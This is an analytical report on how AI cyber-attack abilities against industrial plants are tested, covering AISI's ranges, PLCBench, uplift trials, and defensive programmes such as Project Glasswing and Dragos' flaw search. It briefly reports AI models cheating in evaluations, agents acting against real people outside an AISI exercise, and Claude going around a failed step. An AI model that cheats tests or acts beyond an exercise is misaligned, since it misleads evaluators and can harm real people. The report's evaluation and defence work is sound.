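Three successes in ten attempts do not mean that the true success rate is 30%. A model that succeeds 20% or 45% of the time could easily produce the same result. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common version for small samples is the Wilson interval:

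```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.3 and n = 10, the interval is centered at 0.356 and extends 0.248 to each side, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 11% to 60%. With no successes in ten attempts, the interval is 0% to about 28%.

The two intervals overlap between 11% and 28%. A model with a true success rate of 20%, for example, could have produced either result. (AISI's April post gives ten attempts for The Last Ones but no number for Cooling Tower, so the second interval assumes ten there too. Fewer attempts would make it wider.)

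Overlapping intervals don't prove that the versions were equally good. Suppose each version made ten attempts, and each of the 20 attempts was equally likely to be among the three that succeeded. The probability that all three would belong to the May version is 10/20 × 9/19 × 8/18, or about 10.5%. This is low enough to suggest that the May version was better, but it doesn't rule out luck.

The improvement is probably real, since the May version also finished The Last Ones twice as often as the April version, and no earlier model had finished Cooling Tower at all. But the size of the improvement is very uncertain, because "from 0% to 30% in a month", if quoted as a rate of progress, rests on three runs.

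More attempts would narrow the interval and would not be very expensive. AISI puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A hundred such runs would cost about $8,500, and if 30 succeeded, the interval would be 22% to 40%. Mythos may cost more per token, but even several times that amount is small compared with the cost of building a range.

### What a larger budget buys

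The score also depends on how many tokens AISI lets a model use. AISI measured steady gains from extra computing on simulated attacks. Its *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports the same pattern on shorter cyber tasks, where each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million.

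That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so the success rate rose by an average of 5.4 percentage points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the success rate would reach about 35% at 100 million tokens and about 41% at 200 million. The pattern can't continue past 100%, but it shows why a test that allows few tokens can miss a dangerous ability.

AISI reports in *More compute, more capability* that no model finished the range The Last Ones with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million, it would have concluded that no model could finish the range. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones do, so a low limit hides some of the progress between generations.

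In tests on its ranges, AISI found that Mythos was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to improve further with more. With a higher token limit, the April version might have finished Cooling Tower and the May version might have finished it more often, so scores at a fixed limit are best read as minimums.

However, a larger token budget may not help equally at every stage of an attack. AISI found the strongest gains where an agent can check its own work and recover from mistakes, and suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is missing, slow or noisy. An agent learns at once whether a login worked, but after changing a pump's setting it may have to wait an hour to see the effect on the tank, while other pumps and customers' taps also change the level. Extra tokens might therefore help more with the IT part of an attack on a real plant than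 with its last stage.

The cost of a long run is unlikely to deter a serious attacker. AISI estimates that 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both open-weight models. Neither was as capable as Mythos. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives no separate scores for Cooling Tower but says the results on its other ranges were "broadly consistent".

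Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but an open-weight model could match the May version around the end of 2026 if such models stay no more than seven months behind. This is a rough guess, and AISI warns that its comparison doesn't predict whether open-weight developers will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made.

### Nobody was defending the plant

AISI acknowledges that its ranges are easier than real targets. The networks in The Last Ones and Cooling Tower are small, the model already has access, and there are no defenders or defensive tools to stop it. The model also faces no penalty for actions that would set off security alarms.

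The missing alarms greatly affect how to interpret a success rate. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who could make ten independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. At 11%, the bottom of the interval, that chance would be about 69%. But if the first failure alerted the utility, which then shut the attacker out, the chance would stay at 30% or 11%.

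The success rate for a single attempt would probably fall too. In the range, a model can try hundreds of things that don't work and use up only tokens, whereas at a real plant any of them might expose the attack. A model that knew it had to avoid detection might make fewer and better-chosen moves, but Cooling Tower can't show whether that would work because it gives the model no reason to avoid detection.

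Many utilities do not monitor their networks closely, though. Cooling Tower has no defenders, so it is a poor model of a large grid company with a security team on duty all night, but it may be a fair model of a town water department with four employees. AISI concluded from the April tests that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended business networks once it had access. Some water utilities have similar networks.

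A small network is also easier to explore. The Last Ones has about 20 machines, while a regional utility may have thousands, many of them irrelevant to the attack. But a real network may offer attackers routes that its owners don't know about, whereas the designers of these ranges put the flaws in place. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Harder ranges since May

In April, AISI said it planned to test models on hardened and defended ranges, with active monitoring, detection software on individual machines and real-time response to incidents. It repeated in May that it would add active defences, but its ranges still had none in July, when it published the comparison with open-weight models.

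That month AISI tried out a new range alongside an existing one, using seven models. Some agents took action against real people outside the exercise, and AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), AISI had tightened its controls enough to resume most testing by 1 October. The changes include monitoring evaluations as they run, which is a precaution against agents getting out of control and does not simulate a security team for them to evade.

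*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) describes the hardened range that AISI had planned, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Despite its name, Zero Energy simulates a company network, not an industrial plant. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI spent five months on the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

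OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, and its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in all 11 attempts that ran to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. Constantin reports a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before.

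The small sample matters much less here. The Wilson interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts runs from about 76% to 100%, so even at the low end the model would usually succeed. However, the conditions favoured the models. AISI turned off their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. Zero Energy therefore tests whether a model can get through stronger security, but not whether it can do so while defenders are looking for it.

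A leading model could probably now score well above the three in ten recorded on Cooling Tower in May, although none of these results is a score on the range itself. Both early failures came in the IT part, and the best models have since become much better at attacking IT networks. Anthropic describes its later models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it had released. Townsend reported that the models in Booz Allen's October laboratory test met every objective on physical equipment.

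There is less sign of progress in avoiding detection. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that average success rose from 94% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% with GPT-6 Astra on simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, even though GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy. The two organisations may mean different things by "hardened", or Irregular's targets may have been harder.

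One evaluator's scores are not enough to show that evasion is improving more slowly in general. If it is, active defenders in Cooling Tower would probably slow the best models more than the stronger controls in Zero Energy did. Adding them would also show how much protection a utility gets from watching its network, which neither range can measure.

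## Stormbreaker and the design of tests for physical harm

On 16 July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced Stormbreaker, a testbed for language models and agents in power systems and other OT. CESER, the department's office for cyber security and emergency response, developed it with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The announcement (CESER, 2026) describes the testbed's methods but gives no results, and neither organisation appears to have published any since.

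Stormbreaker extends Mjölnir, an earlier testbed that DOE launched at the same laboratory to help utilities and technology companies assess and improve the AI models used in the energy sector. CESER objects that ordinary benchmarks give different models the same fixed list of tasks, so only the model varies. In use, an AI system's performance also depends on its standing instructions, the user's request, any guidance on particular skills, its tools and the environment it works in. Stormbreaker lets testers vary all of these, using two methods that CESER calls configuration transfer and limit discovery. Utilities can apply these methods to defensive tasks or to attacks.

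### Changing one component at a time

In configuration transfer, testers change part of the set-up, keep the rest the same and measure the effect. Suppose a water utility wants an assistant that reads the overnight alarms and names the faulty equipment. In this invented example, the assistant gets 60 right out of 100 old alarms with known causes. It gets 78 right when testers give it the utility's equipment list, and 64 when they use a newer model without the list. Keeping a good equipment list would therefore help this utility more than paying for the newer model.

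The newer model's score with the list is still unknown. It might be 82 if the two gains simply add up, or 95 if only the newer model can make full use of the list. With three options for each of the six components that CESER names, testing every combination would take 729 set-ups, whereas changing one component at a time would take only 13.

*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) ran an experiment of this kind on digital substations, where the equipment that protects and switches the grid communicates over a network. It gave five models 81 security tasks, with and without tools made for substation equipment. On tasks involving a live emulated device, GPT-5.1 scored 60% with general tools and 98% with the specialised ones, while the open-weight model Qwen3.5 went from 26% to 82%. On tasks that only required reading configuration files, GPT-5.1 scored about 95% either way.

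A tester who had given Qwen3.5 only general tools would have concluded that it was bad at operating substation equipment, when it mostly lacked suitable software. That isn't a very lasting obstacle, because somebody only has to write the software once.

In *PLCBench*, agents attack simulated processes through real PLCs. Zhou and colleagues repeated 90 runs, changing the information the agents received instead of their tools. The agents got a fuller view of the process, including intermediate measurements and the state of the control loop, and runs that ended in sustained harm rose from 38 to 57. Several kinds of information were added at once, so the result doesn't show which kind mattered. It does support the paper's advice that a person or program allowed to read detailed plant data shouldn't automatically be allowed to change settings.

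### Raising the difficulty until the model fails

In limit discovery, testers make a task harder in steps until the model can no longer do it. For example, they might hide two conflicting outage requests in a batch of 10, then in batches of 50, 250 and 1,250, with 20 attempts at each size. Suppose the model finds the conflict every time at the first two sizes, 14 times at 250 and 3 times at 1,250. An operator who needs near-perfect results should stay at around 50. California's grid operator, which receives about 700 new requests a day, would have to split them into batches, and the model could miss a conflict between requests in different batches.

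Finding the limit precisely takes many attempts. By the Wilson interval, 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate of 84%. The testers would need about 73 successes in a row to rule out a rate below 95%.

The limit also depends on who is using the model. No operator would rely on a tool that works 3 times in 20, but an attacker with many possible targets might accept that success rate. A test of attacks should therefore continue well past the point where the model becomes unreliable, and report the success rate at each level instead of a single limit.

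Testers can make a task harder by enlarging the network, withholding information, strengthening the protections or choosing a more complicated process, and a model's limit on one of these may be a poor guide to its limits on the others. In *PLCBench*, on the two PLCs that agents found easiest to use, the four models other than GPT-5.5 succeeded in 15 of 24 runs with a single tank and 3 of 24 with four connected tanks. The drop suggests a limit on how complicated a process these models can handle, but the two tasks also had different goals and protections, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

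### Five kinds of test

Testers can apply both methods to almost any test, from a quiz to a model of a whole plant. What they can learn about physical harm depends mostly on the test they start with.

Knowledge questions are the kind of test that takes the least work. The best public example in this area is EPRI's power-sector test. Its scores are useful to a utility choosing an assistant, but they are weak evidence about a model's ability to carry out attacks, because answering questions about what a relay does doesn't require being able to operate one.

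Isolated hacking puzzles require the model to do something, such as find a hidden string of characters or change the state of a device. *CritBench* is the most useful OT example because it separates reading from acting. Its tasks are small, and the median GPT-5.1 run took 25 seconds and cost three cents. When a model opens a circuit breaker in one of these tasks, a value changes in software, but the task doesn't simulate any resulting loss of power.

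Competitions also use puzzles. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025) describes an AI system that entered a 48-hour OT competition with more than 1,000 teams and held first place for about an hour on the first day. This result compares the system with people but does not measure uplift, because nobody gave the human teams the system to see how much better they would do.

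Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains why AISI wanted to move beyond puzzles. The networks in puzzles are usually tiny, with every machine visible to every other, and seldom include false leads or security monitoring. Puzzle designers also leave out the long, boring exploration that a real intrusion involves, because people play these games for fun. Ghanem suspects this exploration includes some of the bottlenecks most worth measuring.

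Cyber ranges, by contrast, include exploration. Cooling Tower is the main public OT example, but a model can fail before it reaches any OT, as the April version of Mythos Preview did when AISI tested it. *NRT-Bench* (2026) simulates a nuclear control room in which language models are the operators and face attempts to mislead them over several rounds of conversation. It tracks 14 measurements, such as pressure and water level, and six critical safety functions. It declares an emergency if any of the six functions is lost. It tests AI operators rather than AI attackers, but it shows that a range can include alarms and safety functions.

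The fourth kind joins real hardware to a simulated process. *PLCBench* is the best documented example, although the Booz Allen test also moved physical equipment. The fifth kind compares people who have a model with people who don't, and nobody appears to have published such a trial for attacks on OT. The last row of the table is an office-IT trial by the research organisation RAND, included for comparison.

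| Test | Process obeys physics | Working safety system | Operators respond | Active defenders | Physical outcome is the score | Comparison without the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI's questions | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| *CritBench* | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Cooling Tower | Not published | Not published | Not published | No | Not published | No |
| *PLCBench* | Yes, simplified | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
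| RAND's trial (IT only) | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

### What counts as harm in *PLCBench*

*PLCBench* does best on this list because of how Zhou and colleagues score it. A simulator records the process ten times a second, and they apply fixed rules to that record to determine whether the harmful condition lasted 30 seconds. The agent's own account doesn't affect the score. Scores need this kind of checking because models take forbidden shortcuts. Every model in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* tried to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rate as 8% to 14% of runs.

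Zhou and colleagues also ran each set-up for an hour with no attacker, to check that the process didn't go wrong by itself. They then ran a hidden script that caused the harmful condition, which proved that the goal was achievable. If an agent failed after that, the equipment was unlikely to be at fault.

The definition of harm is still rather mild. In the simplest task, the agent had to keep a tank more than 85% full for 30 seconds, and a tank at that level hasn't overflowed. The protection in the control program acted only at 90%, so levels between 85% and 90% counted as harmful but didn't trigger it. This mistake is realistic, but the table entry is "partly" because the protection shared the PLC with the ordinary controls. A separate safety system, with its own sensor and a switch wired to the pump, would be harder to defeat, but *PLCBench* can't be used to measure how much harder.

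The tests also had no one playing the operator. In 115 runs the agents caused an abnormal condition that lasted at least five seconds, but in 40 of those they failed to reach the full goal. A real operator might have been distracted, or might have needed several minutes to notice an alarm and respond. Operators would probably stop many of the attacks counted as successes here if the process took hours to become dangerous, such as a water tank slowly emptying, but they could do much less about a fast electrical fault.

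Active defence is the most practical missing element to add, because software can provide some of it. In *Stinging the Swarm*, an automatic defence detected 2,400 attacking agents and moved them onto a copy of the controller, where they could do no damage. All of the agents used the same open-weight model and had the same destructive goal, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a more careful attacker would behave. But it shows that testers can run a defended OT target thousands of times, which they could not do with a human security team.

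### When a large gain leaves harm rare

Most tests cover only part of an attack, so somebody has to work out what a better score on one part means for the whole. Suppose an attack has three stages: getting into the control network, finding out which settings matter, and keeping the process in a harmful state despite its protections. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the chance of completing all three is:

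```
0.5 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.015, or 1.5%
```

Suppose a model doubles the first probability, from 0.5 to 1. The attacker then gets into the control network every time, which would be an alarming test result, but the chance of causing harm is only 3%, and the first probability can't rise any further. Doubling the last probability instead, from 0.1 to 0.2, also gives 3%, but that probability could still rise much further. At 0.5, the overall chance would be 7.5%.

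A three per cent chance of harm from a single attempt is low, but it is twice the previous chance, and models may also increase the number of attempts.

*PLCBench* provides real figures for this calculation. On the real PLCs, agents changed a value that mattered to the process in 137 of 240 runs (57%), and 75 of those 137 runs (55%) ended in sustained harm. Much of the early difficulty was in learning to communicate with each make of PLC, so Zhou and colleagues also tried a software PLC with one common interface. All 60 runs there changed a relevant value, but only 30 ended in sustained harm. Success at the first stage rose from 57% to 100%, and the overall rate of sustained harm rose from 31% to 50%. Harm was not rare in this case, because the later stage was much easier than in the invented example.

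The multiplication works only if each probability applies to attempts that have already passed the earlier stages. Testers who measure each stage separately usually get an average over all targets, and this can be badly misleading. Suppose half of all utilities are careless and half are careful:

| Utility | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 7.2% |
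| Careful | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04% |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3.6% |

The stage averages are the same as before, and multiplying them gives 1.5%, but the true average is 3.6% because the attacks that pass the first stage are mostly on careless utilities, where the other stages are easier as well. Real utilities probably follow this pattern to some extent, since one that leaves a default password in place is unlikely to have an excellent safety system.

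Attackers differ in the same way. GPT-5.5 changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and caused sustained harm in 38 of those. The other four models changed one in 97 of 192 runs and caused sustained harm in 37 of those. GPT-5.5 was the best model at the early stages and was also much better than the others at the last one. The overall success rate of nearly a third therefore understates the best model's rate of 79%.

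The way an attacker completes one stage can also make a later stage harder. An intruder who gets in by trying thousands of passwords may set off an alarm, and the operators will then be watching when the pump settings change. A test that starts a fresh model at each stage, on a plant where nothing has happened yet, will miss this.

### Trials of people with and without a model

To measure uplift, researchers can run a randomised controlled trial, which randomly assigns people to work with or without a model. RAND ran one for AISI between September 2025 and January 2026. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 people attempted three chains of office-IT challenges, with half of the participants using models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

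Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. On the easiest one, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical backgrounds, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. The gain for novices was largest on the first questions, perhaps because AI gave them enough basic skill or confidence to keep going. Refusals also hindered the people with AI. Half of them met at least one, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests.

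These results were soon out of date. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The follow-up had no human participants, but the original trial had already shown that people rarely succeeded at the harder challenges. A novice who can install the agent clearly gains a great deal on these tasks.

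The group without AI remains useful after the models in a trial become obsolete. An OT trial could recruit such a group once and compare users of new models with it for some time, though the comparison would become less relevant as free models improved.

Trials may also show that good test scores don't lead to success in practice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* describes a trial in which 153 novices carried out laboratory tasks. Only 5.2% of those with a language model completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, even though models do well on biology benchmarks. The result probably applies only partly to OT, because an agent can send commands to a PLC itself, while a novice in a laboratory has to handle the equipment in person.

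The main practical problem with an OT trial is finding enough people. A standard approximation for the number needed in each group is:

```
n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²
```

Here p₁ is the success rate without the model and p₂ the rate with it. The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For the invented attack above, detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3% would take about 1,530 people in each group, roughly 20 times as many participants as RAND had. If everybody started at the last stage, detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 people in each group.

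This is a good reason to concentrate on bottleneck tasks, as Aguirre and colleagues advise. In OT, the obvious candidate is understanding the industrial process. Researchers could give people the documents for an invented plant and ask them to predict what happens to each tank when a pump stops. This would measure the skill that specialists thought attackers lacked, without teaching anybody to attack a plant.

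Trials with operators are feasible too. In *Managing the unexpected* (2025), 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, responded to alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. The researchers divided them into four groups of 23 with different kinds of support, including AI (not necessarily a language model). Putting similar participants in charge of a *PLCBench* process while an agent attacked it would fill one of the empty columns in the table. Students aren't experienced operators, but a test with them would be much better than one with no operators.

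### What researchers can safely publish

A detailed account of a successful test could help an attacker repeat it, but a success rate alone is almost impossible for others to check. Zhou and colleagues plan to release their test software, process models, scoring rules and the outcome of every run. They are withholding attack scripts, the exact commands that worked and complete records of successful runs on the real PLCs. Other researchers will be able to check how the team counted 75 successes out of 240, and to rerun the experiments on the software PLC.

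*NRT-Bench* uses an invented plant. It draws only on public regulatory documents and contains no data from a real plant, so publishing its variables and alarms doesn't expose anybody's equipment. The methods a model uses in the test can still work on real plants, so the transcripts need separate review. Software that testers write to help a model also needs review, because it may work just as well outside the test.

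Whether to publish stage-by-stage results is harder to decide. The finding that more process data led to more harm gives defenders a reason to protect that data and attackers a reason to look for it. Publishing it seems right, because a competent attacker would want the data anyway, but a utility might well have treated its pressure readings as harmless.

Publishing model names involves a similar trade-off. Frenos withheld them, but Zhou and colleagues published a score for each model, and a single, widely available model accounted for half of the successes. An attacker could have learned which model to try first by testing several in an afternoon.

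Publishing the tasks can spoil the test for future models because, as Ghanem points out, solutions to public hacking puzzles end up online. Testers can reduce this problem by publishing some sample tasks and keeping the rest private, but this makes their results harder to reproduce.

Governments already use labels to show how widely information may be shared. CISA and ASD's ACSC marked their December 2025 principles TLP:CLEAR, a label for information that has minimal or no foreseeable risk of misuse and that anyone may pass on. Agents' overall success rates would usually qualify for this label. A record of how an agent got through a particular utility's network would be too easy to misuse, and should probably go only to that utility and the makers of the equipment.

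CESER invites utilities, grid operators and technology companies to contact it about demonstrations and joint work on Stormbreaker. A utility that tests a copy of its own network will want to keep the results private. CESER could still publish success rates for invented networks, along with the models, tools and number of attempts at each level of difficulty. It could also publish success rates for the defensive tasks, which are less sensitive and more useful to a utility deciding whether to buy an assistant.

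## Language models in the hands of infrastructure defenders

An agent that can attack a plant is also useful to the plant's defenders if they run it against a copy of the plant. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), part of the US Department of Energy, did this with Claude in the summer of 2025 and published an account in January 2026. AI companies and the US government have since promised infrastructure operators much wider access to strong models, but very few measured results from OT have followed.

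### Rehearsing an attack on a simulated water plant

After an attack, defenders elsewhere usually receive only a written description of it. To find out whether their own defences would stop it, they have to rebuild the attack and run it on a test system, a practice called adversary emulation. According to PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026), rebuilding a sophisticated attack can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A company that has spent this much has little incentive to share the details.

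PNNL's agent, ALOHA, uses Claude to do most of the rebuilding:

1. A human defender describes the attack in plain English and asks ALOHA to recreate it.
2. Claude works out the steps and carries them out, partly with tools that the researchers wrote beforehand. If a step fails, it tries to fix the error itself.
3. ALOHA runs the rebuilt attack against the target system in an isolated, offline environment.
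4. The defenders strengthen whatever the attack got through, and ALOHA attacks again.

The researchers tried this on a simulated water treatment plant that PNNL runs for CISA. The attack had more than 100 steps, and the work took three hours. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* calls the exercise a proof of concept and says it used Claude Sonnet 4, which was no longer one of the company's leading models when the account appeared.

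PNNL estimates that the same job would normally take weeks, but neither account describes anyone rebuilding the attack by hand for comparison. PNNL writes that "defending" against the attack took three hours, while Anthropic says that reconstructing it did. Anthropic's version is easier to believe, because people still have to decide how to change a plant's defences. The saving is probably still large, since even if a specialist needed just one 40-hour week, Claude would have been about 13 times as fast.

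Speed matters because defenders need to repeat the test. Suppose a utility has descriptions of ten attacks. If one specialist needs two weeks to rebuild each attack, all ten would take 20 weeks, so the utility would probably test only two or three. If each takes three hours, the specialist could rebuild all ten in a week, and the utility could run them again whenever it changed a firewall.

But neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports how many attacks the plant's defences stopped before and after the changes, or what happened to the simulated water. The exercise is good evidence that a model can speed up testing, but only indirect evidence that it can make a plant safer. It also covered known attacks, so a plant that passed could still be vulnerable to a new one.

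Claude's persistence makes the results a little harder to interpret. In one run, a tool failed and Claude switched to a different known technique to reach the same goal. A determined intruder would do the same, so this makes the rehearsal more demanding. But a defender who wants to know whether a particular barrier works has to check that Claude ran into it rather than going around it.

A program that turns a written description into a working attack would also be useful to an attacker. PNNL's advantage was a realistic plant to practise on, which most attackers and most water utilities don't have.

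### Who gets access to the strongest models

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 by giving about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to search their own software for flaws. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more, in over 15 countries and in industries including power and water. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new organisations. Two OT security companies, Dragos and Nozomi Networks, have announced that they joined.

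Many of the new members make software that other organisations rely on, and Anthropic estimates that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An attack on a town's water utility would never affect that many, but an attack on the manufacturer of its PLCs might. Starting with manufacturers makes sense because one fix to a widely used PLC can protect thousands of plants if they install it.

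OpenAI aims its offer more directly at operators. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promised $1 billion in subsidised access to its cyber security models, training and technical support over about six months. The US part, Daybreak for America, prioritises organisations with few resources, including water systems, grid operators, local governments and community banks. For water security, a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of public organisations, will also train an initial group of defenders. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products.

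After the summer's attacks on water systems, OpenAI also offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free model use and technical help. It says teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed fixes while water service continued. It doesn't say how many utilities took part, or whether the flaws were in PLCs or office computers.

The US government has mostly tried to connect operators with companies like these. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave CISA 30 days to help agencies, states and infrastructure operators, including local utilities, get cyber security tools. These tools include the most capable models "where appropriate". The order provides no new money and does not entitle utilities to use any model.

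The order also required a clearinghouse to check newly found flaws and coordinate their repair. S&P Global (2026) reports that the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. Separately, the order called for a voluntary arrangement in which developers could give the government a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners. Developers and the government would choose those partners together. A utility might benefit without using the model itself if a partner found a flaw in the utility's equipment.

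On 31 August the White House and Texas began Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot for water utilities. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* says participants get security assessments, hands-on help with repairs and new defensive tools. A dozen companies, including Dragos, Forescout, Microsoft and Google Cloud, promoted their contributions at the launch. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* quotes National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as saying the aim is to "find out what works" and expand it.

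Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, and the launch announcement doesn't specify how many will take part or how the organisers will measure success. To find out what works, the organisers could assess every participant at the start but help only half of them for the first three months, then compare the number of exposed PLCs or unrepaired flaws in each half.

| Programme | Who gets help | What they get | Measured results in OT |
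|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | About 200 organisations, many of them software makers | Claude Mythos Preview | Dragos' search of its own software |
| Daybreak for America | Operators, local governments, banks and others | Subsidised OpenAI models, training and support | No figures |
| Executive order of 2 June | Agencies, states and infrastructure operators | Help in getting tools, sometimes including leading models | No figures |
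| Project Watershed 250 | Participating Texas water utilities | Assessments, repairs and defensive tools | None yet, as the pilot runs until about the end of February 2027 |

### What Dragos found in its own software

Dragos' *Refuted by Default* gives the only detailed figures. It describes how the company used Mythos Preview on software that its customers run to monitor their control networks. A flaw in such software could give an intruder a way into the plant the software is meant to protect.

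In the largest search, about 6,900 agents spent three days on 63 collections of code and reported 2,094 possible flaws. Other agents then tried to disprove the reports and rejected about 79% of them, which left 440. Dragos had the model look for ways to combine flaws into longer attacks and tested ten of these on a running copy of the product. Five worked completely, four worked partly and one failed. The model had rated eight of the ten as critical, but only two kept that rating after testing.

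A model's raw list of flaws can be too long and too inaccurate for a busy engineer to check. Checking 2,094 reports would take an engineer about 350 hours even at ten minutes each, and most of that time would be spent on false ones.

Dragos also describes a run that used 68.7 million tokens and confirmed no flaws, because its test account had no permission to reach the code in question. After that was fixed, another run confirmed 12 flaws using 3.7 million tokens. A utility that saw only the first result might have concluded that its software was safe.

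Dragos says it used its normal patch cycle to repair all the flaws it identified. This is a success for OT defence, though the conditions were nearly ideal. Dragos had the source code, the design documents, test systems and the engineers who wrote the software. It argues that these give defenders an advantage over an attacker with the same model, who has to work from the finished product and public documents. The argument is sound for manufacturers, but a utility usually knows no more about the inside of its PLCs than an attacker who buys one. Dragos doesn't compare Mythos with human testers or older tools on the same code, so it is unknown how much the model improves on them.

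### One flaw on its way to a pump station

Glasswing's first partners found flaws much faster than anyone could repair them. By 22 May they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, Anthropic had by then reported 1,596 flaws to open-source maintainers, only 97 of which had confirmed patches. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without the details. The low number of patches isn't very surprising for a project only six weeks old, but the complaint about details is fair.

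Most of that software runs on ordinary computers, which are relatively easy to update. Suppose instead that a model finds a flaw in the firmware (the built-in software) of the PLC at the town's pump station. A safe repair would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer confirms the flaw, writes an update and tests it on every version of the PLC that it still supports.
2. It publishes the update with an advisory that explains who needs it.
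3. The utility sees the advisory and works out whether it owns any of the affected PLCs.
4. Its operations, safety and maintenance staff approve the change, and an engineer tests the update on a spare PLC with a copy of the pump program.
5. The utility waits until it can safely stop the pump.
6. The engineer saves the existing program, installs the update and checks the pump, the alarms and the pressure switch. If anything is wrong, the engineer restores the old version.

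A model could help with most of the first four steps, but it can't make the town use less water so that the pump can stop. *You Can't Patch a Running Plant* (Solsona Zea, Moreno González and Stockinger, 2026) says that opportunities to update equipment may be months apart, or come only at a yearly shutdown. Power Magazine's *Project Glasswing* says that patching power plants and substations often requires a planned outage, the vendor's cooperation and a regulator's approval, so months or years can pass between finding a flaw and installing the patch.

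To see how much the wait matters, suppose the pump station stops for maintenance every 1 October. The first four steps take 140 days without models and 30 days with them.

| Manufacturer learns of the flaw | Update ready without models | Installed | Update ready with models | Installed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November | 21 March | Next 1 October | 1 December | Next 1 October |
| 1 July | 18 November | 1 October the following year | 31 July | 1 October the same year |

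Saving 110 days brings the repair of the July flaw forward by a year, because the update is ready in time for an earlier shutdown, but it doesn't change when the November flaw is repaired. If flaws turn up evenly through the year, about 30% of them (110 out of 365) will be repaired a year sooner and the rest no sooner. The average gain is 110 days, so faster work is still worthwhile.

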